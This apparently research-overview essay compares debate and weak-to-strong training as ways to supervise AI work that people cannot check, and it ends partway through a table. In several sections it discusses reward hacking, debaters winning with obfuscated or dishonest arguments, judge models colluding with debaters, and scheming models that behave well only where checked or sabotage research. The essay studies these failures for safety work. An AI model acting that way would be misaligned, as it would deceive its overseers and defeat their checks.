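# Does debate depend on generalization, and weak-to-strong training on verification?

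## Two ways to train a model whose work people cannot check

Debate and weak-to-strong generalization are two proposed methods for training AI systems to do work that people cannot reliably check. In debate, two AI systems argue before a less capable judge, and training rewards the one the judge picks. In weak-to-strong generalization, a capable model learns from the flawed labels of a less capable supervisor, in the hope that it will outperform that supervisor. Both ideas come from OpenAI. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the other method.

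Researchers usually say that debate relies on verification, because judging an argument should be easier than producing the answer. They say weak-to-strong training relies on generalization, because a strong model may learn the right thing even when some of its labels are wrong. If the two methods actually depend on the same assumptions, one may be a less reliable backup for the other.

### Why feedback runs out

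Developers steer language models largely by feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated behaviour more common. In a newer variant, another AI model does the rating. Both methods also reinforce behaviour that is rated highly by mistake. Burns and colleagues give the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. A human rater could not say with any confidence whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run.

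Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, expect random errors by human judges to average out over the course of training, but worry about systematic ones. If raters reliably prefer a confident tone, the model learns to use one. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because the model tries many behaviours and keeps the ones that score well, so it learns to exploit repeated scoring errors. This is called reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, observed it at Google DeepMind when they trained a model on mathematics problems using rewards from a weaker model. The reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. They needed an answer key to see that the rising reward did not mean the model was improving.

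In December 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan and co-authors from the safety group Redwood Research wrote that ordinary machine learning relies heavily on a labeller who is more capable than the model. Once the model becomes more capable than the labeller, researchers can try either to strengthen the supervision until it exceeds the model's ability again or to get the model to learn well from supervision that remains weaker than it is. Methods that strengthen the supervision are called scalable oversight, and debate is one of them.

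### A debate round

In 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained with a simple form of debate that has two roles, Alice and Bob. One round runs as follows.

1. Alice receives a question, in their case a competition-style mathematics problem.
2. Alice works on it in private and then writes out a solution with a final answer.
3. Bob reads the question and the solution, and writes a short critique.
4. A weaker model, the judge, reads all of this and votes on whether Alice's final answer is correct. It votes eight times.
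5. Alice's reward is r, the fraction of votes in its favour, and Bob's is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, Alice gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

Alice and Bob are the same model under different prompts, so training teaches that model both to solve problems and to criticize solutions. The judge stays fixed during training. In a longer version, Alice gives a rebuttal before the vote. The rewards don't depend on the answer key, which the researchers use only to measure what is happening.

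The 2018 game was more symmetrical. Both agents answered the question and took turns making short statements, and then a human picked the winner. Irving and colleagues illustrate it with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller might not have thought of either fact, but can easily weigh each one once an agent raises it. The scheme depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

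"AI safety via debate" supports the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. A judge H that can carry out only fast (polynomial-time) computations can answer a question q alone by computing H(q), which covers the class of problems known as P. If one AI system may supply evidence x, the judge can settle any question of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts". These questions make up the class NP, the problems whose answers are easy to check. An opponent who may reply with any y extends this to "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts". If the two sides alternate for a number of turns that grows polynomially with the length of the question, the same judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, but only if both sides play perfectly.

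Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a question it could not answer alone. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers lie below a billion. The judge cannot count them, but can test a single number. Alice must also state the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half is false too, and Bob says which. Alice then has to split that half, and after about thirty halvings the two disagree about one number, which the judge tests. The judge does only some addition and one primality check, while Bob does much more work because Bob has to know at every step which half contains the error.

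Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy and leave how real judges behave to be tested by experiment. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) showed people debates between two copies of an AI model about unfamiliar scientific topics and asked which of two statements was true. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer. When weaker AI models judged the debates, accuracy rose in some settings and fell in others. A human judge who is right 58% of the time would still reward the wrong side in about two rounds out of five.

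Two practical details of the 2018 proposal bear on generalization. To save human time, Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the human verdict and letting it judge most of the debates. The debates can also stop once training is over, so the model then answers users' questions with no opponent to attack its answers. The hope is that it still answers as though one were there.

### A weak-to-strong run

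Burns and colleagues wanted to study how people might supervise superhuman models before such models existed, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a plain-language account of the work, describes future humans as "weak supervisors" in this sense.

For the language tasks, the researchers split a dataset in two and fine-tuned (further trained) an already trained small model, the supervisor, on one half, using labels known to be correct, called ground truth. The supervisor then labelled the other half, with some mistakes. Next, the researchers fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels without showing it the correct ones. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the larger model on ground truth. They call its score the ceiling because it represents what the large model can do when its supervision has no errors.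 All the scores come from test questions with known answers.

Burns and colleagues hope the student can outperform its supervisor because a large model has already picked up a good grasp of many tasks from its original training on text, so the labels only have to indicate which task is wanted. But the student is trained to match those labels, and they note that with unlimited data it would presumably match them perfectly, errors included. How well the method works depends a good deal on what the errors look like. The student cannot reproduce random errors, but if the supervisor is usually wrong about long questions, the student can learn to be wrong about them too.

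The standard measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60% on the test, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%. The student has gained 12 of a possible 20 points, so its PGR is 0.6. PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor, 1 if it reaches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor. In the 2023 results, PGR ranged from about 0.5 on language tasks to about 0.1 on predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that human researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 on one task and its Claude agents 0.97.

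A PGR score depends on the baseline. Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered about 45% of the gap in their experiment. Their baseline was the same model trained with the same judge and no critic, which peaked at 72.6% accuracy, against 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with ground truth. The weak-to-strong formula would instead use the judge's own accuracy on the problems, 66.7%, which raises the debate run's PGR to about 76%. Both figures are correct, but a reader who compares a debate PGR with a weak-to-strong PGR is probably comparing different quantities.

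The larger limitation is that computing the ceiling requires ground truth, which Burns and colleagues acknowledge won't exist for tasks that only superhuman models can do. Researchers can therefore use PGR to evaluate the method only on tasks where people could have trained the model on correct labels.

### What "verification" and "generalization" can mean

Both words cover several different things, and a good deal turns on which one a writer has in mind.

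Verification can mean scoring outputs during training or auditing a finished model to judge whether it is fit to use. A debate judge scores outputs thousands of times, so each verdict must take few resources, and each one directly affects the reward. An audit happens far less often, can use far more resources per case, and can draw on evidence other than outputs, such as the model's internal workings. Burns and colleagues list the two jobs separately in their overall plan, in which techniques such as scalable oversight or weak-to-strong training align the model, and evaluators then validate the result with deliberate attacks and interpretability (the study of a network's internal workings). The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, draws a similar line between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it.

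Either is possible without the other. Even if a judge scored every training answer correctly, we might still not know how the model behaves on questions that never came up. A team could also train on labels that nobody was able to check and then catch a bad model in the audit. But audits are limited too, as *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) explains, because nobody can safely give an advanced system the chance to do serious harm just to see whether it does. Auditors must instead use stand-ins, such as honesty tests, and then judge how much those reveal.

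Generalization has at least four meanings in this literature. Weak-to-strong training is named after one of them, in which the student learns what the supervisor was trying to convey without learning the supervisor's mistakes.

Easy-to-hard generalization is a different problem, in which the labels are all correct but cover only easy cases. Burns and colleagues tested this with chess puzzles. Models trained on easy puzzles improved on the full test set, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than a model with no puzzle training. In practice the two problems often occur together, since a weak supervisor tends to make most of its mistakes on hard examples.

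Domain generalization means applying what was learned in one field to another. Radhakrishnan suggests training models on difficult work that people can evaluate well, perhaps the design of cryptographic protocols, and hoping that the good behaviour transfers to AI safety research. People may be better at checking cryptography only because more of them have worked on it for longer, in which case the model would not have to generalize to harder work. Radhakrishnan's intuition is that this kind of transfer will be easier than generalizing from easy tasks to hard ones.

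The last of the four is training-to-deployment generalization, in which the model behaves in use as it did in training, although the inputs have changed. In a footnote to *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (2023), Jan Leike calls it "quite different from weak-to-strong generalization", though similar techniques could apply. Leike co-authored the original weak-to-strong paper, so the distinction deserves some weight. Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, describes the most dangerous case, in which developers can train and test a model only on inputs where bad behaviour would be survivable, and then have to rely on it where bad behaviour could be catastrophic. In Carlsmith's account, better evaluation helps with the safe inputs, but good behaviour on those must still generalize to the dangerous ones.

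The standard weak-to-strong experiment does not test that step. Its training and test questions come from the same kind of data, so a high PGR is evidence about learning past the supervisor's errors but only very indirect evidence about deployment. The problems may also compound, since a change in the inputs can greatly amplify the damage from confidently wrong labels, according to *Trust Functions* (2026), a paper on deciding which weak labels to trust.

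### The argument for a shared weakness

According to one argument, the two methods succeed or fail together, because one failure may defeat both. Debate needs generalization, since the model must stay honest in situations that its training debates did not cover. Someone must also establish that a student in weak-to-strong training learned the right thing from the wrong labels, which requires verification.

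Buhl and colleagues write that models trained with debate may not keep playing their best strategies in deployment, so their plan is to keep scoring and retraining the model while it is in use. Leike concedes that applying weak-to-strong training to tasks nobody can evaluate involves a "leap of faith on generalization". Leike would rather not rely on that, and points to other validation techniques, including scalable oversight.

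In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask whether alignment techniques fail under the same conditions, in which case combining them would add little protection. They consider seven techniques, including debate and weak-to-strong generalization. Burns and colleagues had already warned that many alignment plans that look different "depend on heavily correlated assumptions".

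Buhl and colleagues worry about generalization from training to deployment, which Leike's footnote distinguishes from weak-to-strong generalization. A student could learn a task without copying any of its supervisor's mistakes and still behave differently once it is in use.

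## The view that the methods rest on different assumptions and can back each other up

In December 2023 Leike wrote that scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization could each solve the problem alone if they worked perfectly. If either failed, developers could rely on the other. Leike expected to use both in practice and thought the best mix would depend on engineering details.

The same month, Ansh Radhakrishnan's *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization* called the two approaches "orthogonal" because one improves the labels and the other improves what a model learns from them.

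Suppose a supervisor mislabels 20% of cases, and a model trained on those labels copies every mistake and adds none of its own. Debate might cut the labelling errors to 10%. Better training might instead get the model to copy only half of the original mistakes, which would also leave it wrong 10% of the time. With both improvements, the model would be wrong 5% of the time, and if either failed, the other would still halve the error. The case for this independence is clearest when each method works under ideal conditions.

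### Debate between perfect players

The original argument for debate starts from a pessimistic view of generalization. In Irving and colleagues' complexity analogy, a model trained on a judge's answers can learn those answers and smooth out unsystematic errors, but it cannot go beyond them. Weak-to-strong researchers hope this view is too pessimistic. Debate should work even if the view is correct, because the extra ability comes from the debate game and the judge only has to decide who won.

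"AI Safety via Debate" proves that if both debaters play perfectly, a suitable fast judge can reach the right verdict on any problem in PSPACE, even one that would take a computer longer than the age of the universe to solve. The proof relies on the known result that every PSPACE problem can be rewritten as a game in which two players alternate moves and a quick check at the end decides the winner.

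The board game Go illustrates this. Suppose Alice claims that the first player can force a win from some position, and Bob denies it. There are far too many possible continuations for anyone to inspect, but Alice and Bob can play the game out, and a novice who knows the rules can count the score. If both play perfectly, whoever was right wins.

This argument concerns only the best moves available on the question being debated, so it doesn't depend on whether the debaters have seen similar questions before. Irving and colleagues' one machine-learning experiment likewise used players with no training. It used a standard set of handwritten digit images. Two players saw the whole image, while the judge saw only the pixels they revealed. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false digit named in advance, and they took turns revealing single pixels, six in all. A search program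 chose each move by trying 10,000 continuations against that judge on that image. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels, and the honest player won 88.9% of the debates.

Irving and colleagues describe this as the limit of debaters with "no generalization error", but add that the judge does have some. The judge was a neural network trained on randomly chosen pixels, and in the debates it was shown pixels that an opponent had picked to mislead it. So even this clean version of debate removes the need for generalization only for the debaters.

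Perfect play is also a strong assumption. Irving and colleagues say that no practical system can achieve it, and they call their hope that nearly perfect play would be honest too "far from a solid argument". The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Without it, honesty can be intractably harder than deception in some debate games, according to the research agenda of UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. A dishonest debater may build an argument so complicated that the opponent knows it is wrong but cannot find the faulty step. In the prime-counting game, for example, Bob might be sure that Alice's total is false but lack the computing power to recount the primes and find which half of the range contains the error.

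Debate also needs a good enough judge. Irving and colleagues infer from the theorem that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' ability limits debate, and they leave open whether people are above that threshold. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) found something like a threshold for AI judges on code and logic problems, where debate beat simpler methods once the weak judge was capable enough. Some evidence also supports the idea that stronger play favours the truth. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that judges became more accurate as researchers optimized the debaters to win, and describes this as "weak evidence" for the claim about perfect play.

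### Labels that only point

In the ideal case for weak-to-strong training, the model already knows the answer and the labels only have to elicit it. Burns and colleagues reason, for example, that a model that can write complicated code should also have some internal knowledge of whether that code does what the user asked.

A theoretical result makes the idea more exact. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends earlier work on regression problems, in which a model predicts quantities instead of categories. Under certain assumptions, the student beats its supervisor by at least the amount by which the two disagree:

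student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between student and supervisor

If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the student ends up 0.10 away from the supervisor's labels, the student's error is at most 0.20. This is because training moves the student to the point nearest the labels within the region of everything it could learn to predict. If that region has no dents or holes, and contains the truth but not the flawed labels, that point is closer to the truth than the labels are.

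Anyone can measure how much the student and its supervisor disagree without an answer key. If the assumptions hold, a developer could therefore know that the student had improved on its supervisor without checking any outputs. This is probably the best argument that weak-to-strong training does not need verification. But one of the assumptions is that the truth lies within what the student can easily learn, and the amount of disagreement cannot show whether it does.

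Burns and colleagues offer some evidence that the strong model can already have useful knowledge before the weak one supervises it. In their language experiments, the large models had read many correct human answers during their original training, which might have made the right concept unusually easy to bring out. To address this, they also had an older image classifier label pictures for newer vision models that had never trained on labels. The newer models still recovered about half of the gap between the classifier's accuracy and the accuracy they reach when trained on correct labels.

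Another of their experiments shows how the ideal case can fail. The researchers added a sentence to every question giving the supervisor's opinion, so that the student could match the labels by repeating that opinion. PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with a technique that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers. This fits the formula above, since a student that copies every label never disagrees with its supervisor and so has no guaranteed gain. Burns and colleagues expect superhuman models to be very good at imitating people, even without such a hint.

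These results also complicate the calculation of 20%, 10% and 5%, in which a student copies half of its supervisor's mistakes whatever they are. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, students became far more accurate than their labels when the errors were random, but barely improved on equally accurate labels from a supervisor whose mistakes they could reproduce exactly. A judge might be wrong 20% of the time, half from careless slips and half from a persistent bias. Without debate, a student might ignore the slips and be wrong 10% of the time. If debate removes the same slips and leaves the bias, the labels get better but the student is still wrong 10% of the time, so the gains from the two methods add up only if they remove different errors.

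### Using both

Leike lists eight ways to combine weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight. The one that involves debate directly works like this:

1. People judge a set of debates.
2. Developers train their most capable model on those verdicts, using the best weak-to-strong technique they have.
3. That model judges new debates, and its verdicts supply the rewards for training.

The trained judge in the 2018 proposal could be weaker than the debaters, because judging is supposed to be easier than debating. Leike uses the strongest model available as the judge, in the hope that it will generalize well from the human verdicts. Leike said that the OpenAI team had not yet studied how well such a model holds up when other models train against it, and called this an important open question.

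Four more of the combinations run one method on the output of the other. For instance, people can rate answers with the help of AI assistants, and developers can then use weak-to-strong training to turn the ratings into a reward model, which scores outputs during training. In a similar proposal by Radhakrishnan, raters ask a model to criticize both of its own responses before choosing one, and training uses only the choices the raters felt confident about.

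Arrangements like these may well give better results than either method alone, but they don't provide a backup, because if the debaters mislead the judge, the weak-to-strong stage starts from misleading labels. Another of Leike's combinations uses oversight where people can judge with AI help, and generalization where judging is no easier than doing the task, where data is scarce, or where inputs change after deployment. Each kind of task then relies on one method, with no backup if it fails.

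The remaining two combinations are closer to a backup because one method checks a model trained by the other. Developers could train a model with scalable oversight, then score it with a separate reward model trained on human labels by weak-to-strong training. Or they could train a model by weak-to-strong training, then have people look for problems in its behaviour with the model's help. Such a check can catch a failure that the training method missed, but it may be circular if there is no independent reason to trust the checking method. Leike sees validation as one way to use weak-to-strong training without the leap of faith.

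Leike extends this idea to a whole set of consistency checks:

- The model's work on a task should match what it produces when it does the parts separately.
- Its behaviour should fit its own explanations and critiques.
- It should give matching answers to differently worded versions of a question, especially when it cannot pass information between them.
- Its claims should agree with those of copies that went through weak-to-strong training on human labels.
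- Its claims should fit what researchers can see of its internal workings.
- Its statements should obey the rules of logic and probability.
- Its behaviour should match its own reading of the principles its developers have written for it.

A model that passes all of these checks either tells the truth or is, in Leike's words, "an incredibly consistent liar". Each new check raises the ability needed to lie consistently, and with enough checks, developers might make it too hard for even their best models.

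This argument is good as long as each check makes lying harder than it already was, and some may not. For example, a model might answer every question as a clever but mistaken person would. Its answers could be logically consistent, survive rewording and match those of copies trained on human labels, because they all reflect the same human mistake. Looking inside the model might still show that it holds information its answers contradict. So, depending on the lie, noticeably fewer than seven of the checks could add any difficulty.

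Leike also makes a rough estimate of how far each source of help could go. The target is models with up to 10,000 times the effective training compute of a human-level model, or four factors of ten. Simple weak-to-strong training might supply one factor of ten, and the relative ease of judging over doing might supply at least one or two more. Scalable oversight or other techniques would have to supply the remaining one or two. The figure for judging has some basis in data, because the gap between workers' ability to write answers and their ability to judge them was about two to three factors of ten in OpenAI's experiments with its InstructGPT models. Leike calls the target an educated guess with large error bars. Adding the parts also assumes that they don't overlap.

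The two methods may differ most in how they handle deliberate deception. Radhakrishnan proposes evaluating both in two settings. In the first, the models are not scheming, or trying to defeat their overseers, and researchers hide the correct answers and compare how well each method does. In the second, an opposing team supplies copies of the model that try to undermine the method. Radhakrishnan finds it unclear how anyone could be confident that weak-to-strong techniques would work on scheming models. A comment under the post predicts that no weak-to-strong technique will look good in the adversarial setting, but that some oversight techniques will. Burns and colleagues assume that the model is not deceptive before weak-to-strong training starts.

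If the commenter is right, the methods do fail under different conditions, but debate is mostly the one that can back up the other. Debate might catch a scheming model that weak-to-strong training had missed, but weak-to-strong training would be a poor fallback if such a model had found a way to win debates dishonestly.

### Debate as a source of weak labels

Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested one way to combine debate with weak-to-strong training. The weak supervisor was an open Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and the strong model was an open Qwen model with 14 billion. For each question, two copies of the strong model argued for opposite answers over three turns. The researchers then fine-tuned the weak model on the questions, debate transcripts and correct labels. The rest of the procedure was standard weak-to-strong training.

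In the best version, four weak supervisors each read a different debate about the same question, and the researchers averaged their predictions. The table gives the trained strong model's accuracy in per cent, with the share of the gap recovered in brackets.

| Test | Weak supervisor, no debate | Student, no debate | Student, one debate | Student, four debates | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
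| SciQ (science questions) | 90.0 | 91.5 (44.1%) | 91.7 (50.0%) | 92.6 (76.5%) | 93.4 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 86.0 | 88.0 (51.3%) | 88.2 (56.4%) | 88.7 (69.2%) | 89.9 |
| CosmosQA (reading and common sense) | 87.5 | 88.2 (30.4%) | 88.4 (39.1%) | 88.8 (56.5%) | 89.8 |
| AnthropicHH (human preferences) | 48.8 | 49.5 (35.0%) | 49.5 (35.0%) | 50.2 (70.0%) | 50.8 |

The four-debate version did best on every test. It also beat two other forms of help from the strong model, including one-sided advice. Lang and colleagues note that one-sided advice is fairly easy to beat, because the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time.

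The percentages in brackets look more impressive than the accuracies. The gains over training with no debate are only 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points, because the gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling is so small. The human-preference result means very little, because even the model trained on correct labels got only 50.8% there, which is about chance, and the 70% is a share of a tiny gap.

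Most of the improvement also comes from having several debates. On the first three tests, one debate added 5 to 9 percentage points to the share of the gap recovered, and going from one debate to four added another 13 to 27. Averaging four supervisors that had all read the same debate added less than 3 points on those tests. Lang and colleagues attribute the gain to the variety of arguments. An example in their paper suggests why a single debate might not help much. The question is whether electromagnets lift scrap iron, and the debater on the wrong side claims that they can only hold it. The other debater replies, in effect, that they do lift it, so the opponent is wrong. Longer debates did not improve the results, apparently because the models had trouble following them.

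The experiment offers encouraging but limited support for the view that the methods are separate. It shows that debate can produce better labels and that a stronger model can benefit from them. But the PGR figures use a supervisor that had not read the debates as their baseline, so they don't measure how much the student improved on one that had. A student that merely copied the better labels would also score above zero. Because one method feeds into the other, the experiment can't show whether either would compensate if the other failed. The debaters also weren't trained to win, so the experiment leaves out the pressure to exploit a judge's weaknesses.

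*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) had used a similar design a year earlier, but its weak model acted more like an ordinary debate judge. It read both sides' final explanations, decided whether the proposed answer was right, and passed on its decisions as labels.

### Training where people can check

Radhakrishnan proposes training a model on cryptography, where strong verification is available, and then using it for AI safety research. This avoids weak labels where possible and relies on the model's good behaviour generalizing from one domain to the other.

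Researchers could also use the checkable field to test oversight methods. They could hide the known answers, give a less capable supervisor help from debate or another method, and see how often the supervisor reached the right conclusion. They could run these tests on the model they planned to deploy, so they would not have to extrapolate from a weaker one. Weak-to-strong experiments that use small models in place of people don't have this advantage.

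Radhakrishnan hopes for a modest transfer, such as from cryptography to another branch of computer science. Transfer from cryptography to population ethics might be harder than transfer from easy problems to hard ones. Radhakrishnan also expects that models will eventually have to generalize to harder work, but perhaps only after AI has contributed a great deal to safety research.

Radhakrishnan admits a weakness in the proposal. A model can probably tell cryptography from safety research, so a scheming model could do excellent, honest work wherever people can check it and cause trouble where they cannot. Its training record and test results would look the same as a trustworthy model's. Better checking in cryptography would not help, because the checks would already be accurate.

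### Whether weak-to-strong generalization is a method

Some researchers think it is a mistake to treat debate and weak-to-strong training as rival methods. They see the weak-to-strong experiment as a model of the oversight problem, and debate as one method that researchers could test in it. Burns and colleagues allow for this use, writing that their setup can compare scalable oversight methods with methods based on generalization.

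Part of the disagreement is about what "scalable oversight" means. Weak-to-strong training counts if the term covers any way of getting good behaviour from a model when people can give only limited or unreliable feedback, but not if it covers only methods that strengthen the supervisor. Usage varies even among organizations that work on both kinds of method. Anthropic describes scalable oversight as the research area concerned with aligning models smarter than people, and weak-to-strong supervision as a "problem". UK AISI also credits the 2023 paper with identifying a problem.

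But the objection also bears on whether the methods can back each other up. Debate gives developers a procedure to follow, with two players, a judge and a rule for the rewards. The basic weak-to-strong procedure is ordinary fine-tuning on flawed labels, and "generalization" is the name for a good result. Burns and colleagues also tested other techniques, such as rewarding a student's confidence in its own answers or training a chain of models of increasing size. A developer whose debates had failed could switch to those techniques, but merely hoping that the model would generalize well would not give them another method to try.

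Radhakrishnan partly agrees but still calls the approaches orthogonal. Radhakrishnan writes that researchers should treat them as one research direction and compare any technique from one side with the best from the other. The two had developed separately largely for practical reasons. In 2023, debate needed a weak model that could at least follow instructions, while weak-to-strong experiments were most interesting when the gap in ability was very large, and few pairs of models met both conditions.

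## Where debate relies on generalization

The proof about perfect debaters concerns one question at a time. A developer who trains a real model by debate needs it to stay honest on questions that nobody debated in training, even though the judges make mistakes. In May 2025, Buhl and colleagues set out what such a developer would have to show. All four worked at UK AISI, and one was Geoffrey Irving, who was lead author on the original debate proposal.

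Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case for debate, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases tend to rely on tests that found nothing wrong with the finished system, whereas aircraft engineers can point to careful decisions throughout the design. This complaint applies less to the debate sketch than to most, because the sketch's central evidence is a theory of how training shapes the model. But much of the evidence doesn't exist yet, and Buhl and colleagues say the argument is not strong with current techniques.

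The system in the sketch is an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. The danger is that it could sabotage the research, for instance by reporting false results. Developers send a question to the agent in an offline datacentre. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours, does what would take people a week or two, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. They ask only about facts and methods in AI research and avoid questions that involve value judgements.

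The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has brought the two debaters close to an equilibrium of the debate game, where neither could earn noticeably more by playing differently.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction stays small while the agent is in use.
4. The setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

The third claim is plainly about generalization, but the first two depend on it as well.

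### What has to carry over

In the sketch, as in the 2018 proposal, a model judges debates in place of people, so it has to predict how they would have judged debates they never saw. Buhl and colleagues split this requirement into two parts. People must make few systematic errors about the facts, and the judge model must make few when predicting people's judgments.

Their main worry about the judge model is that it might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps by colluding with the debaters. But a judge model can also fail without any intent to deceive. Suppose that in the debates people judged, the side with more citations was usually right. The model might learn to reward citations, and its predictions would match people's verdicts until a debater started citing irrelevant papers. Because this would win debates, training would reinforce it. Training can therefore lead the debaters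 towards debates on which the judge model is least reliable. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a later research agenda, lists generalization error in reward models as an obstacle separate from the limits of human judgement.

The people whose verdicts the model imitates also have to be reliable in fields where nobody can check those verdicts. Buhl and colleagues suggest holding trial debates in a field such as mathematics and comparing people's verdicts with the known answers. But accuracy in mathematics may not carry over to fields without known answers, which they list as a possible "defeater", meaning something that would undermine the evidence. Developers could still look for known biases in those fields, but they might miss unknown ones.

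Research advice may well differ from mathematics. An experienced researcher may rightly sense that a project will fail but be unable to prove it step by step, and Buhl and colleagues concede that debate may not be able to establish truths of this kind. They worry more about false claims that a debater can defend convincingly, for example by changing the meaning of a word. One part of an argument might use "safe" to mean that a model passed its tests, and another to mean that it will do no harm. A judge who sees only one part would not notice the switch. Mathematicians define their terms precisely, so a good record in mathematical debates might be weak evidence of how often judges would miss such switches in research advice.

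The debaters train on a sample of questions and then have to argue well about others. Equilibrium depends on average reward, so the debaters can come close to it while doing badly on rare questions. Suppose the agent is right on 99% of ordinary questions but on only half of an unusual kind, which makes up 1% of the training questions. Its error rate in training is about 1.5%. If the unusual kind makes up 20% of the questions in use, the same agent's error rate rises to nearly 11%.

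The theorem that Buhl and colleagues hoped would support their second claim is also about averages. It covers a form of debate designed for obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can find the faulty step. Suppose a number is the product of two enormous primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but no known method finds its factors quickly. Alice can claim that it is prime, divide the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and claim that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows she is wrong but can't say which range contains a factor, so he loses an ordinary debate.

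*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's job from finding the mistake to estimating the probability that each of Alice's smaller claims is true. Alice then picks one claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. If Alice is right, the reward depends on how far off Bob was. When one claim in ten is false and neither player can tell which, Bob can put each at 90%. Alice will usually pick a true claim, where Bob is off by only 10 percentage points, so the trick earns very little.

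Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, Alice answers almost all questions correctly at equilibrium. The proof covers questions drawn at random from a fixed distribution and gives no accuracy figure for any other distribution. One condition is stability, which means that small changes in the probabilities of an argument's smaller claims hardly affect its conclusion. If Alice has only unstable arguments for a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim, which makes debate less useful but not less safe. An earlier version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which caused an error in the main theorem. Three of the authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

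The theorem also needs training to come extremely close to equilibrium. Brown-Cohen and colleagues score arguments by how fragile they are, and give a realistic example that scores 4. For an argument with that score and five levels of smaller claims, the theorem guarantees 95% accuracy only if neither debater could gain more than about 0.0000024 in average reward by changing strategy, on a scale from about −1 to 1. The first claim in the safety case relies partly on watching rewards level off, which could hardly show that training had come that close.

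Last, the agent has to keep behaving well once it is in use. In an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in June 2026, Irving gave an example of how this can fail. Around 2022, Google DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks when it answered factual questions. The team then trained it to write poetry. It still avoided racism when answering questions, but would readily write racist poems. Irving distrusts generalization more than many people at AI companies do. He thinks better models may generalize better, but that developers rely on this too much.

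### Training that never stops

Buhl and colleagues respond to this last problem by continuing to train the agent while it is in use. After each answer or action, two copies of the model debate whether it was right, and the judge model decides. Every so often, developers retrain the model on the results, with the same rewards as before. If the agent starts giving bad answers to a new kind of question, it should lose those debates, and training should correct it. Developers then don't have to predict how the agent will behave on new questions, because they can train it on those questions as they arise.

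The finished research paper gets a stricter check. Developers train a version of the model to assess the paper, hold several debates about it, and use the paper only if it passes every debate. If each debate had an independent 80% chance of catching a false paper, fewer than 1% of false papers would pass three debates. But the debates all use the same judge model, so a paper that exploits one of the judge's biases might pass three debates almost as easily as one.

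There is little practical experience with scalable oversight protocols of this kind. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

The theoretical case for continued training comes from Paul Christiano, another co-author of the original debate proposal. His *Low stakes alignment* (2021) considers settings where any small group of decisions has little effect, so only average behaviour over a long period matters. When the inputs change, the model may do badly for a while, but it adapts as developers train it on the new data. If each decision is minor, the total harm done while the model adapts is small.

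Christiano measures this cost as regret, the difference between the value an aligned model would have produced and the value the actual model produces. The goal is to keep regret within a bound of order ρk√T:

regret ≤ C × ρ × k × √T

- ρ is the most value that a single decision can lose.
- k is the delay before retraining, counted in decisions.
- T is the total number of decisions.
- C is a constant that the phrase "of order" leaves unspecified.

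The table sets ρ = 1, k = 100 and C = 1.

| Decisions (T) | Loss if every decision is as bad as possible | Loss the bound allows | Allowed loss per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.1 |
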